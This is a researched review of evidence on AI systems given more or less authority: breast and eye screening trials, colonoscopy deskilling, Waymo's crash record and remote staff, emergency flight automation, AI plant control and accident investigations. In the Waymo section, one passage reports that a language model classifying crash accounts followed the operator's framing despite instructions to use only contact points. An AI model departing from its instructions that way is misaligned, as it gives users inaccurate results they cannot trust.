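The MASAI trial is the strongest test of AI in screening because it assigned women at random and followed them for at least two years. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each scan for risk, and only scans with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists.

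Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists could see the program's score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only after reading the scan. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, and people made the final decision on every recall.

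Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the last results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these with the earlier results.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
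| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists working with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. They did 44.2 per cent fewer readings, close to the 44 per cent reduction in the interim results from the first 80,000 women.

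The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include cancers that the radiologists missed. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher). The investigators had decided beforehand to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent, and it narrowly passed. The trial is therefore good evidence that halving the human reading of most scans did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it does not show that AI reduces them.

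With AI, the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or before the next one, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer in the following two years (about 82, against 93 without AI). Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had many more cancers to begin with. Most of the extra cancers were probably ones that would have come to light after those two years, or in some cases never.

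Women benefit if finding those cancers early makes treatment work better. But finding cancers that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The evidence is mixed. Radiologists with AI found no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers, and they found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without AI. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The number of tumours larger than two centimetres was similar in both groups. Results from the next round of screening would help, since a group whose cancers were found early should then have fewer advanced ones.

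The trial gives rare evidence of how radiologists respond to a strong AI recommendation. The AI put 655 women in its highest-risk group, for which recall was the default, but radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. If they had merely followed the AI, they would have recalled nearly all of these women, so automation bias cannot have been overwhelming. Hernström and colleagues credit these human decisions with keeping false alarms low.

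It is not clear whether radiologists found the extra cancers because the marks drew their attention to small tumours or because the scores made them search more carefully where cancer was more likely. The investigators intended the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones, using the machine's influence on people instead of trying to remove it. A trial that tested scores and marks separately could settle the question.

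The result may not apply to every screening programme. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening scans. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards. A programme with less experienced readers might gain more from AI, but they might also reject fewer of its false alarms.

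### AI as one of the readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI program each independently read the scans of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's findings available, and decided whether to recall the woman. The investigators could then work out what would have happened with any combination of first readers.

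| First readers | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers missed that another reader flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 | 19 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 | 8 |
| AI alone | 861 | 246 | 23 |

Healthcare in Europe reports the recalls and the cancers found, and AuntMinnie reports that the three readers together found 269 cancers. The hospital afterwards replaced one of its two readers with AI.

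The last row looks like a strong case for removing both first readers, because AI alone led to only four fewer detected cancers than two radiologists, with about half the recalls. Adding one radiologist to the AI led to 15 more detected cancers but also 695 more recalls. That is about 46 recalls for each extra cancer, compared with an average of 3.5 per cancer for AI alone. Whether 46 is too many depends on how much harm a needless recall does, but most screening programmes already accept many false alarms for each cancer.

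However, "AI alone" describes only the first reading. Two radiologists still discussed every scan the AI flagged, and they dismissed many of its false alarms. The study gives no recall rate for an AI that makes the final decision. The last column also leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed, so the true number of missed cancers was probably higher in every row.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how AI performs with no people involved. Across the nine studies it pools, AI detected 73.3 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4 per cent of women without cancer. That is about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with about 15 in MASAI, where people filtered the results. The studies used different programs and settings, and a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss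 more cancers.

Accuracy also varied so much between studies that Ciurescu and colleagues advise every screening programme to test an AI on its own patients first. British studies support this advice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 National Health Service sites, where the system's output did not affect care. The new scans differed enough from the older ones used for testing that the researchers needed to reset the system's threshold. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6 per cent of scans, up from 13.0 per cent in an earlier study at the same site. A person who reads every scan can notice such a change within days, but a service in which nobody reads the scans an AI clears has to monitor the AI's output in some other way.

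### AI clearing scans without a radiologist

The Spanish study of the gate-keeper design, a trial in Córdoba called AITIC, applied two methods to the scans of all 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

According to AuntMinnie, the AI method cut radiologists' readings by 63.6 per cent. The number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, which is about seven more women recalled for each extra cancer found. Both rates rose with standard mammograms, but neither changed significantly with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. The reduction in workload was slightly larger with tomosynthesis.

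The extra cancers must have been found because AI helped radiologists with the scans they still read, since clearing a scan cannot find a cancer. Radiologists could have had the same help with every scan. The case for letting AI clear scans alone therefore depends on how many more cancers would be missed and how much time it would save. To measure the missed cancers properly, the investigators would have needed a third method in which radiologists read all the scans with AI support.

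*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an account by the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI method missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. The first figure is reassuring, especially since only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer in ten of the 11 cases. But the two counts differ by 43, while the detection rates imply a difference of only about 30, so the comparison is best treated as approximate. The AI method also found 35 per cent more non-invasive cancers but only 10 per cent more invasive ones, which makes overdiagnosis a bigger concern than in MASAI.

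Each scan in the Córdoba trial went through both methods, so every woman still had two human readers. This made the trial easier to justify ethically and allowed a precise comparison. It also meant that no woman was sent home solely because an AI had cleared her. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers this use of the program.

### Eye screening and completed follow-up

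In some trials of autonomous eye screening, patients received a result that no doctor had checked. The trial that supported IDx-DR's authorisation measured the system's accuracy. Later randomised trials tested whether an immediate result helps people get care.

The ACCESS trial in the United States enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Half had an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment, and staff referred the others to an eye specialist. Within six months, every patient in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the others. Much of this difference comes from holding the examination during a visit the patients were already making. A nurse photographing patients' eyes for a human grader elsewhere might have achieved nearly the same completion rate.

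An examination protects sight only if patients with abnormal results get treated. In the AI group, 16 of the 25 patients with abnormal results (64 per cent) then saw a specialist, and nine did not. That rate is much higher than the referral group's 22 per cent, but the comparison is uneven because those 25 patients had been told that something was wrong.

A trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating the AI's contribution. In the trial, 275 people with diabetes who needed a referral had their eyes photographed. Some received the AI's result on the spot, while others waited several days for a human grader's. In the AI group, 51.5 per cent attended the eye clinic, compared with 39.6 per cent of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that speed matters when patients have travelled a long way and may be hard to reach later.

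These trials measured access, and neither was large or long enough to show whether fewer people lost their sight. An AI that is slightly less accurate than a specialist could still prevent more blindness if it reaches many more patients. To test this, researchers would have to count everyone who needed treatment, including those who were never examined.

### Skill after AI arrives

Few studies follow clinicians long enough to detect the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. The best-known attempt is a Polish study of colonoscopy published in 2025.

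In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began using AI to point out possible growths at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in both the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

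Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) write in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that this fall of 6.0 percentage points suggests doctors may have come to depend on the AI. Doctors used to seeing a box drawn around each growth may search less actively when no box appears. The doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of this size in three months would be alarming.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, including 734 done with AI. Busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The patients could also have differed in ways the researchers did not record, although the result held after they adjusted for age and sex.

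The examinations done with AI give a further reason to doubt that AI caused the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, also below the 28.4 per cent found before AI was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises adenoma detection. If loss of skill were the whole explanation, doctors would have had to get so much worse so quickly that AI's help could not make up for it. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection both with and without AI. The study is a good reason to measure skill in other hospitals, but fairly weak evidence that AI was the cause.

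MASAI provides limited evidence on the same question because its radiologists read scans both with and without AI. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they had found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the group without AI by the interim analysis. The figure for the whole trial was 5.0. A sudden collapse in skill would have shown up in these figures, but a gradual decline might not have.

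Random assignment also gave the radiologists regular practice without AI. A hospital that uses AI for every scan would not provide that practice, so the trial may overstate how well radiologists there would perform after several years.

### Practice without AI

Ong and colleagues, who include staff from Lufthansa's flight safety department, suggest requiring clinicians to handle a minimum number of cases without AI. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Handling these cases would keep clinicians' skills in use, and the results would give hospitals a baseline for detecting a decline in either the clinicians' or the AI's performance.

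Ong and colleagues also propose surprise sessions without AI, and simulations in which the AI fails and the clinician has to notice. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, while most doctors face no regular test of their diagnostic skill after they qualify. One exception is the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly checks the accuracy of its human graders. Ong and colleagues would delay trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence, because trainees who use it earlier might never learn the skills themselves.

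These are proposals, and Ong and colleagues do not test whether a quota preserves skill or how large it would need to be. If AI improves care, patients treated without it for practice would also receive worse care. At the detection rates in MASAI, a screening service that read a tenth of its scans without AI would find about 14 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women it screened. Radiologists could avoid that loss by practising on old scans, for which the right answer is already known. Endoscopists have to move a camera through a living patient, so they would need either a good simulator or some unaided procedures.

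### Testing more and less authority in one trial

Few trials directly compare restricted with full AI participation. MASAI compared a restricted role with no AI, and the eye screening trials compared an autonomous system with ordinary referral or slower human grading. ScreenTrustCAD and the Córdoba trial applied different arrangements to the same women, but people read every scan. Sossavi and colleagues left results for AI alone out of their pooled analysis of screening because the arrangement had no direct counterpart in clinical practice. This reasoning is circular if the question is whether AI should be used alone, since services are unlikely to adopt an arrangement that nobody has tested.

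A direct trial in breast screening could assign women to three groups, with the same AI program and threshold used in each. In the first group, radiologists would read every scan with AI support. In the second, the AI would clear low-risk scans and radiologists would read the others with the same support. In the third, the AI would also decide whom to recall. Any difference between the first two groups would come from removing radiologists from the low-risk scans. Li and colleagues recommend that investigators specify in advance which cases the AI must pass to a person and what should trigger an override. Otherwise, staff might quietly check the AI's decisions, and the third group would work like the second.

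The trial would have to count cancers that appear between screenings and in the next round, as well as needless recalls and the time staff spend. It would also need to be very large. MASAI's investigators calculated that they needed 100,000 women to rule out a 20 per cent rise in cancers between screenings. Ruling out a 10 per cent rise would take roughly 370,000 women with the same two-group design, and adding a third group would require more.

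The software would probably change before such a trial ended. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026. It used a version of Transpara chosen at the start and did not test newer versions, which may well be better. A screening service could evaluate new versions sooner by continuing to assign some women at random after it adopts AI, and by comparing each new version with the last before giving the new one more authority.

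## Safety records of systems that act without human approval

Some AI systems now work every day with nobody approving their decisions. Their operating records can provide the accident rates that experiments could not. But the companies that run these systems choose the routes and plants, change the software over time, and usually supply the data. A good record may therefore reflect easy conditions or selective reporting as well as a safe system.

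### How much experience a claim needs

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

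In 2013, US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, an operator would need to run them for about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise that to about 435 million miles.

Aviation regulators generally want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from experience alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours. Manufacturers therefore rely on backup equipment and on analysing how each part can fail, which is much harder to do for a system that learned its rules from data.

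| Record with no failures | Failure rate it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 35 days of running a plant | One every 12 days |
| 50 million miles of driving | 6 per 100 million miles |
| 275 million miles of driving | 1.09 per 100 million miles |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 per billion hours |

The calculation assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. If the software or the roads change, the old miles count for less.

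### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, publishes the most detailed record of any driverless taxi operator. Its cars work at level 4 on the driving automation scale. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

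| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 if humans had been driving. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent less common than expected, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent less common. A car can avoid pulling out in front of others more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

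The comparison depends heavily on how researchers calculate the human crash rate. Waymo's researchers began with police crash records and annual mileage for the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles, removed freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. They also counted the vehicles involved rather than the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by total mileage would have made human drivers look almost twice as safe.

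The human injury rate includes an upward adjustment because people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

The human figures are still not adjusted for time of day, and the cities have almost no snow. The average driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Someone choosing between taking a Waymo and driving home sober would want a comparison with sober drivers, but Waymo says the mileage data for that comparison do not exist.

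### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The three researchers read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

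The researchers began with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and discarded about a quarter, including crashes on private land and those with a person driving. They judged 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable. According to Collision Repair Mag, the final count was 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

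Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. The judgements about police reports add more uncertainty, but the researchers would have had to dismiss about 140 reportable crashes by mistake for Waymo's true rate to be as high as the human one.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which human drivers would have had perhaps two crashes. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction, but that is for injury crashes, while the IIHS figure covers all reportable crashes, most of which injure nobody. IIHS also compared Waymo with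 drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, which probably made the human rate too low for a fair comparison. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

Insurance claims provide another check because the other party in a crash usually makes the claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers generally, and 90 per cent less frequent than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so the study is not fully independent.

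IIHS found no fatal crash in the reports it used. By the 3/*n* rule, 50 million miles without a death is consistent with a rate as high as 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes since then, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. There is strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries than average drivers on city streets, but so far only indirect evidence about deaths.

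### Slow streets, empty cars and company reports

Waymo's record could look better than it should if its cars drove in easier conditions than people do. 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of press coverage of the IIHS study, reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Slow crashes injure fewer people, so this difference could make Waymo look safer than it is in the IIHS injury figure. Waymo weights its own comparison by district, which should remove part of the problem, although streets in the same district can have very different speeds.

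*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that nobody was inside the car in 52 per cent of driverless crashes, because taxis travel empty between passengers and to charging depots. Among crashes severe enough for the comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless rate rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap.

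Trips without passengers cannot explain all of Waymo's safety advantage. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an inflated airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. An empty taxi can also injure a pedestrian, and Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than expected. Driving without passengers does prevent some injuries, but a passenger wants to know the risk on an occupied trip.

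Researchers depend on crash accounts written by the companies, which often omit relevant details. Jang found that 18 per cent of the accounts of crashes in which an airbag inflated omitted the airbag, and 46 per cent of the accounts of crashes for which a separate field named a police agency omitted the police. When a language model used the accounts to work out which vehicle had hit the other, it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Jang concluded that the model had followed the operator's framing despite being instructed to use only the contact points. Human readers may be influenced in the same way, although the IIHS team counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable, regardless of the account.

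A more basic weakness is that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a proper comparison. A company with a poor record can keep its mileage private. The results are therefore evidence about Waymo, not about driverless cars in general. Tesla's cars, for example, had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, too few to show much about their safety.

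### The part played by remote staff

Waymo's cars can contact a person for help in confusing situations, such as an unusual road layout. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes this remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person has to monitor the vehicle continuously. Waymo says its staff give advice and the car does the driving. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

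In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. With about 43 cars for each person, the staff could not have been driving them all. This ratio does not measure how often the cars needed help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose this.

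The companies also told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Human involvement made the car less safe in that case, just as a radiologist can make a diagnosis worse by overruling a correct AI result.

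The crash figures measure how the cars and their remote staff perform together. They are valid for that purpose, but they cannot show how the cars would perform alone, or with fewer or slower staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that replies slowed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. An average over ordinary days would hardly reflect this dependence on remote staff.

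### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Regulators have also found dangerous behaviour that crash rates do not capture. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software.

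Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. It paused its freeway service in May 2026, and the next month reported more than a dozen cases of cars entering lanes closed for roadworks. It later resumed the service. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closure, near Burlingame in California, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company can show that they reliably detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

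Waymo then issued two more recalls over how its vehicles handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, The Machine Record reported in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

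The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes that Waymo has cited in earlier disputes excludes freeways, so it is no defence here. A car in a closed lane may also encounter workers who have no reason to expect traffic, so the danger could be serious even though nobody has yet been hurt. California responded in proportion to this evidence by restricting the cars where they had failed and letting them keep driving on city streets, where their record is good.

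The school bus inquiry also shows how software changes complicate a safety record. Waymo's comparison combines every version it has used since its driverless service began. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the average reflects recent versions reasonably well, but a new release could introduce a fault that would not show in the average because of the older miles. Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, since a fleet driving four million miles a week would need about 16 months to reach 275 million. A regulator can instead watch after each release for sudden changes in more frequent events, such as minor crashes or illegal manoeuvres.

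### Systems that take over only in an emergency

Aircraft have systems that act without approval but do almost nothing on a normal flight. These are conventional automation rather than machine learning.

The US Air Force began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time. It waits until the last couple of seconds because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and frequent interference would be dangerous and unpopular. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit it with saving at least ten pilots.

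Garmin's Autoland, available since 2020, is an emergency landing system that a passenger can start with a button, or that can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands, and shuts down the engines. Its first complete use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland took over and landed safely near Denver. Its radio messages reported an incapacitated pilot, but both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they had decided to leave the system on. The flight therefore tested the landing in a real emergency, but with pilots on board who could have corrected a mistake.

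One success in one attempt is very little evidence about reliability. The list of F-16 rescues is more impressive, but by definition it excludes failures. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes that the system should have prevented.

Letting a system act alone is much easier to justify when its trigger is narrow. When the system is right to act, the likely alternative is a fatal crash, so even a system that often failed would save lives. The main danger is that it acts when nothing is wrong. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flights and the system succeeds in 80 per cent of those cases. Over ten million flights, it would save 80 aircraft. If it also took over needlessly once in 100,000 flights, and 1 per cent of those takeovers ended in a crash, it would destroy one aircraft. If it took over needlessly once in 1,000 flights, with the same crash rate,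 it would destroy 100 and do more harm than good.

A driverless taxi lacks the advantage of the F-16's automatic rescue system because it makes decisions throughout every trip and the alternative is usually a competent human driver. The F-16 record is therefore good evidence for automatic rescue but little evidence for letting AI fly the rest of the time.

### Chemical plants and data centres

In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning system from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It had learned in a simulator and adjusted valves that operators had set by hand, balancing product quality against heat use. Staff could still intervene, and the plant kept its ordinary safety equipment. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023 after about a year of use. The two companies reported 40 per cent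 less steam consumption than under manual control.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) describes machine-learning controllers as still on trial in process plants because of the high reliability required. By the 3/*n* rule, a run of 35 days (840 hours) without a serious error cannot rule out a rate of one every 280 hours. Even a full year without a serious error could not rule out a rate of about three a year.

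The plant can tolerate this uncertainty because a controller's error does not directly cause an accident. Engineers estimate the risk by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard fails. Wen gives 1 in 10 as a typical chance that operators fail to respond properly to an alarm. With that failure rate, if the AI pushed the column outside its limits three times a year and a separate automatic shutdown failed 1 time in 100, a dangerous event would occur about once in 330 years. Some plants would need a lower rate, which better safeguards could provide without any change to the AI. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent. A faulty sensor that gave wrong readings to both the AI and the shutdown system would make the real risk much higher.

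From 2016, an AI system developed by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres, and operators applied them. By 2018 the system was making the changes itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible settings and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety limits. The local control system then checked each instruction against limits the operators had set. Operators could take over at any time, and the site returned to conventional control if the AI broke a rule or lost its connection.

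DeepMind's system cut the energy used for cooling by about 30 per cent on average. The company had kept it within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. In later trials at two commercial buildings, a similar system saved 9 and 13 per cent.

Yokogawa has since extended its approach to energy production. In 2025 it reported that several of its AI agents were controlling part of Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where they help remove acidic gases, and that the plant was using less steam, solvent and power. There is no comparable public record of machine learning directly controlling electricity grids. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI trained on past data may act unpredictably in a crisis unlike any in that data, and months of operation without such a crisis cannot show whether they are right.

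Almost all these industrial results measure savings, and they come from companies with a product to sell or a project to defend. Those companies would be less likely to issue a press release about a trial that went badly. To support a claim about safety, they would have to publish how many hours each system had run, how often it reached a limit, how often operators took over, and what would have happened if the operators had not.

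## Accident investigations

Official investigators can often use flight recorders, vehicle logs and interviews to work out, second by second, why people who could have prevented an accident did not. Operating records count accidents but seldom show this. Investigators' reports are therefore a good way to test the common assurance that a person can always override automation. An override is usable only if someone has the authority to act, the information to see what is wrong, and enough time to respond.

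Most of the accidents below involved conventional automation. Only Uber's test car and Cruise's driverless taxi used machine learning.

### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers turned off the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

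The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes what followed. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. A stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

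The crew had full authority but confusing information. They received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays vanished and reappeared, and as the stall began they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. The stall warning also became misleading, because the computers rejected the readings it relied on whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and restarted when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

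The crew also had very little time, since the aircraft left its safe range of flight in under a minute. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so this was the kind of rare and difficult takeover that worried Bainbridge. Yet at first the crew needed to do very little. In a simulation with no pilot input, the aircraft slowly rolled to one side, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

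### Boeing 737 MAX: software the pilots did not know about

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was misaligned, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among the causes of this first 737 MAX crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

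The pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting the power to the motor it controlled. But according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor set off several other alerts at the same time, which overwhelmed the crew. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that the investigators also criticised false assumptions about how pilots would respond. US guidance assumed a response within four seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

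The day before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power and landed safely, but did not fully report what had happened. Bellamy (2019) lists poor reporting by pilots among the causes of the crash, along with the sensor, training, design flaws and weak oversight of certification.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots how to cut power to the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did this when MCAS activated wrongly, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the back-up wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died in the crash. The crew had better information than the Lion Air pilots, but the override Boeing had given them did not work at that speed.

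### Überlingen and Three Mile Island: people overrule the automation

In the next two accidents, the automatic system was right and people acted against it.

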